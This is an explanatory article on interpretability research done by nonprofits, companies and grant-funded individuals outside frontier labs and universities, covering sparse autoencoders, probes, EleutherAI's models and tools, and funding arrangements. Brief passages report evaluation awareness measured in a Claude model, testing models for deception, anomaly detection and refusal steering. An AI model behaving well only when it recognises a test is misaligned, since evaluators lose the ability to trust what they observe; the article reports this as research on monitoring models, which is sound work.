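# Interpretability companies, nonprofits and independent researchers between frontier labs and universities

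## Labs, universities and the organisations between them

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a network's training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting program, and even the developers can say little about how its billions of numerical weights together produce an answer.

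A good deal of interpretability work happens outside frontier labs and universities, though most accounts of the field focus on those two. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have interpretability teams that study their own models. University groups mostly study smaller models that anyone can download. Among the independent organisations, EleutherAI began as a volunteer community, Apollo Research combines interpretability with testing models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting models, and Goodfire is a company that sells interpretability. Some independent researchers live on grants. "Independent" here means outside both the labs and the universities, though labs may still have influence over these groups and researchers.

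### Reading a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims. In practice, researchers support causal claims by changing something inside the network and observing what happens to the output.

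The raw data are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. This example uses a toy layer of three neurons and four short texts, with all figures invented for illustration.

| Text | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | SAE: "French" | SAE: "contract" | Probe score for "contract" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | 1.8, 1.6, 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| French recipe | 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
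| English contract | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| English football report | 0, 1.6, 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A researcher can't tell which topic is present from the activity of one of these neurons alone. Neuron 1 is active for French and for contracts, neuron 2 for French and for football, and neuron 3 for contracts and for football. Neurons like these, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

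A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a fixed pattern across the neurons. Say this SAE has six entries, and two of them are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). To get the strength of the first entry, the SAE multiplies the three neurons by 1, 0.5 and −0.75, adds up, and replaces any negative total with zero. For the French contract that gives 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2. The second entry has its own multipliers (1, −0.75 and 0.5) and comes out at 1, and the other four entries are at zero. Putting the patterns back together recovers the original activations:

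2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.6, 0.8)

A researcher collects the texts on which the first entry is strong and finds that they are all in French. The second entry is strong on contracts. Both entries are features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can describe. The SAE finds the patterns, but the names come from people who read the texts, or from a language model that does this at scale.

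Training favours these patterns over the bare neurons because of the quantity it minimises. In the standard version this is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where h stands for the activations, ĥ for the SAE's reconstruction of them, z₁, z₂ and so on for the strengths, and λ for a constant that the researcher picks. A dictionary whose entries were just the three neurons would also reconstruct the French contract perfectly, but its strengths would add up to 4.2 and not 3. With λ at 0.1 that is a loss of 0.42 against 0.30, and the two-feature description wins. The penalty has a side effect. It rewards understating everything slightly, so the strengths that actually minimise the loss here are about 1.96 and 0.96. Barez and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a main reason for newer designs, among them the Top-k SAE, which has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths.

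The dictionary deliberately has six entries for three neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the overlap with pairs: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. If the hypothesis holds, we would expect polysemantic neurons, and a dictionary larger than the layer is the right tool. But Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. They also note that SAEs can recover readable features where there is no superposition, so an SAE that works well is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

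To build a probe, a researcher instead picks a property first, collects activations for texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a simple classifier on them. In the toy layer, a probe for "contract" might multiply the neurons' activations by 0.5, −0.5 and 1, add the results, and count any total above 0.5 as a yes. That classifies all four texts correctly, including the football report, for which neuron 3 alone would be misleading. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which looks for the roles of a network's components, from concept-based work, which starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it.

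Probes take little compute, but they find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features nobody thought to look for, which helps if the worry is unanticipated behaviour. SAEs have a mixed practical record, though. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results, according to Astral Codex Ten, and attempts to use the maps for jobs like lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A probe that scores well or a tidy SAE feature shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test that, a researcher would subtract the "contract" pattern from the activations and check whether the network stops using legal language.

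### Who holds the models

With *black-box access*, an outsider can only type inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between them and includes partial views, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its next word. In one of the more permissive grey-box arrangements, outsiders can run any analysis they like on the company's system but cannot copy the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company developed and deployed the system.

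Anyone with the hardware can get white-box access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. For a closed model, the developer's staff have this access and everyone else has to ask for it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, described how labs kept models closed for commercial reasons and for fear of misuse, which left outside safety researchers without the access their work required. A later essay, *Model access for third-parties*, warns that the gap between insiders and outsiders could keep growing.

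Labs also have the computing power. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research institute Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The same paper cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that run neural networks) at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of language-processing papers that reported a GPU count in 2025 used nine or more, and that the larger set-ups were concentrated in work that involved industry. Four GPUs are enough to train probes on a small model, but they don't help researchers study a model whose weights they can't access.

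Labs can run experiments on their own models that outsiders with only black-box access cannot. Anthropic, for example, used a linear probe on Claude Mythos Preview to check whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated such recognition between 8% and 17% of the time, and Anthropic then suppressed the concept of being tested inside the model to see how its behaviour changed.

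In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a field split between labs examining their own models and academic groups "studying small open models and hoping their findings generalize". To measure how well such findings carry over, they gave eleven models from four families the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time to see which sentences each answer depended on. Between open and closed models, the typical agreement on answers (a squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67. Agreement on which sentences mattered was only 0.40, so models that give the same answer often rely on different parts of the prompt.

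The gap is smaller than those two numbers suggest. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the easy yes or no right. Once the researchers controlled for the correct answer, the difference narrowed, and it reversed in cases where both models were correct. The tests also covered only classification tasks and left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not expose even the word probabilities the method needs. Still, 0.40 is not a sound basis for a safety claim about a closed model.

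Universities have students, time for theory, and a career system based on publication. That system can make it harder to work with companies. According to *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026), academics need to publish their methods and release enough for others to replicate them, while a company that supplies proprietary data needs control over what is released. The career system also influences what researchers work on. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the interpretability community gives too little reward for showing that a method has practical value, so few researchers try. Many students also leave academia after their doctorates. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure of 70% of new doctorates going straight into industry.

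### How the organisations in between get paid

Interpretability researchers outside labs and universities still need someone to fund their salaries and GPUs, and the funding arrangement largely determines who can stop the work or take it over.

A venture-backed public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit US company that sells shares to investors and names a public purpose in its charter. Delaware, where a large share of American start-ups incorporate, requires a PBC's directors to weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The duty is fairly weak, since only shareholders can sue over it. Investors expect several times their money back through a stock-market listing or a sale, and a lab is a natural buyer.

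A nonprofit has no owners or shares, so nobody can buy a stake in it, although a lab can hire its staff. Its money comes from donors, foundations and sometimes customers, and it must keep any surplus within the organisation. Some projects avoid the paperwork of setting up their own nonprofit by working under fiscal sponsorship. An established charity receives the project's donations, keeps a percentage, handles payroll and accounts, and answers to the tax authorities for the spending. This suits small groups that want to start quickly, but the project has no legal existence apart from its sponsor.

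An individual grant pays a named person to pursue a proposal, usually for some months or a year. The grantee has no employer and a lot of freedom while the grant lasts.

Public benefit corporations and nonprofits can both support themselves by charging fees for services. A client pays for a defined piece of work, such as testing a model before release, and the contract sets out who can see the results and whether anyone may publish them. When the client is a lab, the evaluator depends on the company whose model it is examining for both its fee and its access, which is an awkward position however honest its staff are.

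### Twenty-nine names

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that appeared in January 2025, has 29 authors, and its author list gives a rough picture of who does this work.

| Type | Authors | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 5 | Anthropic (3), Google DeepMind (2) |
| Universities | 9 | MIT (3), Northeastern (2), Harvard, King's College London with Imperial, Tel Aviv, Melbourne |
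| Neither | 15 | Apollo Research (6), Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, Goodfire, Leap Laboratories, MATS, METR, Pr(AI)²R Group, Timaeus |

The review's majority from outside both labs and universities, 15 of 29 authors, may partly reflect who organised it. Apollo wrote the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that paid for it, and six of the 15 are Apollo staff. Without them, the independents are nine of 23. Oxford led the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, where 19 of the 27 authors list a university or a public research institute and only one lists a frontier lab. Six of the 27, including the lead author, list the company Martian.

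Affiliations also change. The journal version of the review, published in September 2025, lists the same 29 affiliations, but it gives a private e-mail address for its lead author, Lee Sharkey, beside Apollo's name, and a footnote marks work done before a move to Anthropic. The list doesn't show who funded each author, whose computers they used, or how much each of them wrote, and it leaves out research that labs never release. According to the review, private-sector teams strongly influence the field, and one consequence it discusses is selective publishing. The count of five lab authors out of 29 almost certainly understates the labs' influence.

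In early 2025, a review of the field's open problems drew on at least ten organisations that were neither labs nor universities. Their role is an open question. They may do work that labs and universities would leave undone, such as building tools that take too much engineering for a doctoral thesis or running tests whose results a lab would rather keep to itself. Or they may mainly supply the labs, by training people the labs then hire and developing methods the labs then buy. An organisation can do both in the same year. To judge a particular case, it helps to know whether a lab or university was already doing the same work, who paid for it, where the staff went next, and whether the organisation has ever published something that a paying lab would have preferred to keep quiet.

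## EleutherAI: open models and open tools from a volunteer community

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that trains language models, publishes them with their training data, and writes free software for studying them. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3. Almost no large models were public then, according to EleutherAI's own history. The volunteers released a training dataset called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

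EleutherAI wrote in its *year two preface*, which announced the institute, that its researchers had needed hands-on access to something like GPT-3, and that in 2020 the only way to get it was to train one. Once other organisations were releasing large models, EleutherAI could turn to the work it had wanted the models for, including interpretability.

By then the volunteer arrangement was breaking down. Most contributors couldn't keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job, and many core members had left. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an AI alignment company, and other members had started the groups CarperAI and MedARC. Gao went to OpenAI, where he led a 2024 project that trained SAEs on GPT-4. In early 2023 the remaining members incorporated as a nonprofit, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit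 ran it, and Leahy stayed on the board.

### Who pays, and for how many people

The institute's first backers included the AI start-ups Hugging Face and Stability AI, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, the cloud-computing company Lambda Labs and the design-software company Canva, according to Data Phoenix's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. None of these is a frontier lab. The most important grant for interpretability is from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. It recommended $2,642,273 over four years (about $660,000 a year) for Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, to do research and hire others.

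Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a company that sells accounting services to nonprofits, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but doesn't give the year. If the institute spends roughly what it takes in, its assets would last less than four months. The revenue figure is also hard to interpret because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder commits to it, so one grant could make a lean organisation look much richer than it usually is.

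EleutherAI has shrunk since 2023. According to its website in late 2026, it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its *Staff* page lists 13 people, only three of whom (Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo) are on the interpretability team.

### Models with a complete training record

The institute's best-known contribution to interpretability is Pythia, a suite of 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The team trained all 16 on the same public data in the same order and saved each model at 154 points during training. It published all 2,464 checkpoints, along with tools for rebuilding the exact sequence of training data.

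A researcher who finds something inside a finished Pythia model can go back through its checkpoints to see when it formed, then look up the data the model was being trained on at that point. An ordinary open-weight model comes only as the finished network. The suite also lets researchers make the same comparison across many model sizes trained on the same data. *Pythia* names the lack of suitable model suites as a main reason researchers knew so little about how training and scale interact, even though more language models were public than ever.

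Research on memorisation shows what this makes possible. Language models can recite some passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. With Pythia, the researchers could look up where a passage came in training and check whether the model could recite it. They found that a passage's position didn't affect whether the model memorised it. The memorised passages closely followed a Poisson point process, meaning they occurred at a steady average rate throughout the data and clustered no more than chance would produce. So a developer can't protect a sensitive passage by moving it to the beginning of training. An outsider can test whether a closed model recites a passage, but usually can't find out when or how often the passage appeared in training.

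The checkpoints also let researchers test whether interpretability findings still hold as a model continues training. Companies keep training their models after release, but most interpretability research examines one snapshot. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task, across 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. It found that circuit analyses were consistent across training and model size, which is reassuring for anyone who has to work from a snapshot. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Amsterdam and Brown University.

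### Labelling features by the million

An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, sometimes millions, and people or software must work out what each one responds to. EleutherAI maintains two free software libraries, sparsify for training SAEs and delphi for describing their features and scoring the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) explains the method behind delphi.

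The software first collects examples of text where each feature is active. The researchers ran models and their SAEs over 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired. This share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with short passages from a dataset closer to the SAE's training data. The choice of text therefore determines which features the software can describe.

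Next, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, writes a description of each feature. Delphi gives it 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths included. One feature fired on phrases like "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. The choice of snippets has a large effect on the description. Using only the strongest examples gives a specific description that often misses the feature's weaker uses. Sampling evenly across all levels of strength can give a description so broad that it means little. Random sampling from a wide set covers more of the feature's behaviour, but sometimes captures the strongest examples less well.

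This costs about $200 per million features, so one cent pays for fifty descriptions.

The last step is to score the description by using it to make predictions. In OpenAI's 2023 method, called simulation, a model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues mostly use a simpler test of whether a reader given only the description can tell where the feature is active.

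| Score | What the scorer does | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on every token | Expensive |
| Detection | Picks out the passages in which the feature is active | Does not test whether the description identifies the right word |
| Fuzzing | Picks out the passages in which the right tokens carry the highlighting | A description can score well by naming the word and ignoring its context |
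| Surprisal | Checks whether the description makes the passage easier to predict | Agrees least with the other scores |
| Embedding | Measures the similarity between description and passage with a small model | Fastest, but the researchers had explored it little |
| Intervention | Infers the description from text that the model writes while researchers alter the feature | Comparisons need interventions of equal strength |

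Intervention scoring exists because some features have no tidy pattern in the text that sets them off. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would earn on an even mix of passages. For a feature like this, the researchers let the model write some text normally and some with the feature altered, and calculate

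S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the description, p is the probability that the scorer assigns to it after reading the text, and E is an average over prompts. To take invented numbers, if the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 0.08 after the altered text and 0.02 after the normal text, S is log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat a single word, which is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

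A description that scores well may still work poorly on ordinary text, where any one feature is rare. Each feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of relevant contexts, or fewer than 100 passages in a million. A description that wrongly accepts only 1% of the other passages would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million, so most of the passages it picked out would be wrong.

Other groups have since worked on the descriptions themselves. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Apple found that plain-English labels can be vague and inconsistent, and replaced them with a structured language that was just as accurate and more concise. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose rival descriptions and test them on prompts written for the purpose, which produced better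 labels than writing them in one pass. Transluce, another nonprofit, trained small models to describe neurons. EleutherAI's own *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description from the test, because a low score can mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or that the model described it badly.

### Same data, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If SAEs recovered the units that a network really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern at several layers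 of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE.

SAEs trained with the standard penalty gave more consistent results across seeds than the newer Top-k SAEs, even when the researchers held the number of active features constant. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a complete list of what the model uses.

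How much this variation between seeds matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a detector for legal language can take a feature that fires on contracts, test it on new documents, and use it if it works, even if another seed would have produced different features. An auditor who trains one SAE, finds no feature for deceiving the user, and reports that the model has no such concept has much weaker evidence, since a second SAE might have found one. A detailed account of how a model reached an answer that relies on named features needs at least a check that the same features appear again.

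Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the result look less damaging in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

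They also propose an explanation for the instability and tested it on synthetic data. Some concepts may occupy a plane or a larger space inside the network rather than a single direction. Two surveyors can describe every position in a flat field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Likewise, SAEs trained with different seeds can recover the same space but split it into different directions.

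I think this means SAEs can still describe a network's overall structure, but it doesn't justify treating every individual feature as a real unit.

 

Agreement in function is weak evidence that features are reproducible, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### A test on networks that have learned nothing

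University groups use EleutherAI's models and software to check EleutherAI's own methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol tested whether description scores would drop if the network under the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had never been trained.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Another version was the Pythia checkpoint from before the first training step, which EleutherAI had published along with the later ones. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word. They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 features from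 each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them by fuzzing.

On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, where random networks scored relatively low.

The likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random network's activations still carry information about the current word, so an SAE can find a feature that fires only on "contract", and a language model will label it accurately. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

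The result concerns average scores, and Heap and colleagues say SAEs may still capture things in trained networks that random ones lack. They tested only the Pythia family, and they cite earlier work on chess that found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised network as a baseline. A developer who advertises high-scoring SAE features without this baseline hasn't shown that the features reflect anything the model learned.

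The Bristol group based its SAE training on sparsify and its scoring on delphi, so EleutherAI supplied the models, the training code and the scoring method that turned out to be flawed. Delphi's contributors include an L. Farnik, presumably the study's co-author Lucy Farnik. Other open material came from Google, which released the Gemma 2 SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used, and Meta, which released the Llama models.

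### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI still studies how models change during training, and now lists this work as a research area called Interpretability Over Time. The practical aim, according to EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time*, is to learn how people training a model can induce or suppress a behaviour. The interpretability team also works on behavioural problems such as deception, sycophancy and evaluation awareness, and on safeguards for open-weight models.

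Open-weight models are hard to safeguard because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI researchers and collaborators removed text related to biological threats from the training data before training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, while earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so other safeguards are still needed.

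Several of EleutherAI's interpretability papers report that a method falls short. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying features linked to refusing harmful requests made a model harder to trick into answering them, but lowered its performance across several benchmarks, even on harmless inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's internals could be used to detect when it was behaving unusually. Detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Unlike a company that sells steering or monitoring, EleutherAI has no such product to give it a reason to keep quiet about results like these.

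### Keeping up on donated computers

EleutherAI relies on other people's computers to train models, which could leave it studying models that no longer matter. Its record partly supports this concern. In 2022 it released a model of 20 billion parameters, but its 2025 projects trained models of about 7 billion, while the labs' budgets grew enormously. Donors can also leave, and computing grants end. Biderman told the US Senate that EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and the German nonprofit LAION held the only major grant for AI research on the US government's largest supercomputer. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, an entry in a user-edited database, names a Department of Energy programme, INCITE, as the source of supercomputer time. In the same Senate statement, Biderman asked for more public funding, which suggests that the existing arrangement is not enough.

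EleutherAI no longer has to train the largest open models, because companies release them. Paulo and Belrose ran their seed experiment on Meta's Llama, and a team can describe a million features for less than the price of a cheap laptop. Researchers can also find faults in a method without a frontier model, as the seed problem appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters. The institute has some computing power to share, according to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, and it runs a five-week online programme each summer for people with little research experience.

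This reply works for methods but much less well for claims about particular frontier models. Heap and colleagues got different results at 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, so other findings may also change at much larger sizes. Downloading a company's model doesn't help with the memorisation question either, because companies seldom publish their checkpoints or their training data in order. Somebody has to train models from scratch and release everything. EleutherAI has been working on the data for this with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it perform about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 of the same size. A successor to Pythia at the scale of current frontier models would need far more computing power than any of these projects used.

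## Interpretability researchers working on individual grants

EleutherAI employs its staff, though donors supply much of its computing power. Some other interpretability researchers have no employer and live from one grant to the next. Such grants supported the early development of several of the field's shared tools and of Timaeus, a small nonprofit that is now part of an organisation with a $160 million grant.

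### What a grant pays for

One of the main sources of these grants is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The grants covered many topics besides interpretability, including prediction markets and podcasts. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

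Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained in the same report that he based stipends on what the person could earn in industry, minus 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Someone who could earn $200,000 at a company would get $140,000 under the first rule, or about $182,000 with a 30% premium. Habryka was reconsidering the policy after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had cut the money available to such projects.

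Public records of individual grants are short. Entries such as *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* on Longterm Wiki, an unofficial site that copies the fund's database, are one sentence long. The monthly figures below are each grant's total divided by its length in months, before tax.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Stated purpose | Per person per month | Record |
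|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 12 months | Shard theory and interpretability of reinforcement learning | $18,300 | Bergal and colleagues |
| Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | 6 months | Study to move into alignment research, with a focus on interpretability and polysemanticity | $11,700 | Longterm Wiki |
| Javier Ferrando Monsonís and Oscar Balcells Obeso | $60,000 | 4 months | Applying interpretability to hallucinations | $7,500 | Longterm Wiki |
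| Bryce Meyer | $90,000 | 12 months | Maintaining the software library TransformerLens and making large changes to it | $7,500 | Longterm Wiki |
| Yuxiao Li | $35,000, plus $10,000 for computing | Not given | Independent "inference-based" interpretability research | – | Longterm Wiki |

Most of these entries give a topic but no result, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a grant delivered anything. Some grants have no public record because 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to report on theirs.

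A grantmaker can fund a researcher whose direction they disagree with, but a lab would be unlikely to hire someone on those terms. Turner worked on shard theory, the idea that training gives an AI many separate drives, each active in particular situations, rather than one overall goal. Habryka wrote that he strongly disagreed with Turner's research direction. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because the work kept producing more insight than he had expected and he wanted to reward research that showed him to be partly wrong.

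Many newcomers first go through a mentoring programme. The best known is MATS, formerly SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with established ones. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when the programme lasted eight weeks. That is seldom long enough to finish a project, and a scholar who wants to continue outside a lab or university needs a stipend.

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, gives individuals called regrantors a budget and lets them choose whom to fund. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away a total of $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund argues that someone granting their first $100,000 will often do better than a professional granting their last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible for tiny projects by unknown people. But the document is a fundraising appeal that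 lists the programme's biggest successes, so it isn't evidence of how often regrantors choose badly.

Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at labs. For 2026, Manifund wants regrantors with this background to add their own money to their budgets, and it has already piloted the idea with Leo Gao, the EleutherAI co-founder who went to OpenAI. The labs have no say in these grants, but an independent researcher may still be able to cover living costs because someone at a lab liked the proposal.

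Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes much larger grants, often to a group built around one person. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to do interpretability research, write open course materials and run a mentorship programme.

### TransformerLens

To study a model, a researcher has to read its activations partway through a computation and sometimes change them. TransformerLens, a free software library that Neel Nanda created, makes this easy for open-weight models. It places "hooks" throughout the network, where the researcher's own code can copy or overwrite the activations before the computation continues. For example, subtracting a "contract" pattern from the activations takes a few lines of code.

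Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in April 2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he writes that Joseph Bloom, another independent researcher, had asked whether he might be interested, and that he started part-time. The LTFF's $90,000 grant also dates from April 2024. By mid-2025 he needed more money, and the project asked on Manifund for $10,000 to pay him for two months, adding that $30,000 would cover him for the rest of the year. It later reported that it had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

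He used that time to work on a new version of TransformerLens. Earlier versions rewrote every model into one common format so that researchers could use the same code on all of them, but according to TransformerLens, adding a new model design meant reimplementing it. Version 3 loads models differently. A TransformerLens progress note reported "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models in the test version, compared with 200 in version 2.

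Meyer then had to step back before the final release. Since February 2026, TransformerLens has had a new primary maintainer, a former colleague of Meyer's who had begun contributing a few months earlier. This is presumably Jonah Larson, whom the project's page now lists beside Meyer. A lab would advertise the job, but both handovers depended on personal contacts. Bloom happened to ask Meyer, and Meyer's former colleague happened to be interested.

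### SAELens

Bloom had worked for more than two years at a company that builds software for exploring biomedical data. In July 2023, after six months of independent research, he received $25,000 from Manifund regrantors for another six months. That is about $4,200 a month, less than any of the stipends in the table. He used the grant to release SAELens, a library for training and studying SAEs. He also worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs. When TransformerLens reached version 2, Meyer removed its SAE code and sent users to SAELens.

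David Chanin wrote the library's updates in spring 2026. The main one deals with the lack of a correct list of the features in a real network, which makes SAEs hard to judge. Chanin's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, uses 16,000 artificial features that he knows in advance, so he can check how many an SAE recovers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that he tested five SAE designs on it and let Claude try to improve the scores without supervision. A good score is necessary but doesn't guarantee that an SAE will work on a real network, because real features may be less well behaved than synthetic ones.

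Bloom went on to lead work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players guessed what a neuron responds to. Austin Chen, a Manifund regrantor, gave him $2,500 for the working demo and estimated that the engineering alone was worth $10,000–$20,000. Language models were already labeling neurons, and one commenter asked why people needed to do it. Within months Lin dropped the game. He and Bloom turned the site into a reference for researchers and uploaded about 295,000 features from Bloom's SAEs.

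Each feature has a page that shows the texts that activate it most strongly and an automatically written description. Visitors can type in their own text to see whether the feature responds. They can also amplify a feature and see how the model's answers change, without running the model themselves.

In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin wrote that Neuronpedia had used up all its previous funding by 9 February 2024 and that he was paying the bills himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and support. He asked for $250,000 for a year, of which he expected to pay about $90,000 in tax. He budgeted $3,000–$5,000 a month for servers, $3,000 for contractors and $5,000–$7,000 for his own living costs. The LTFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme later funded him.

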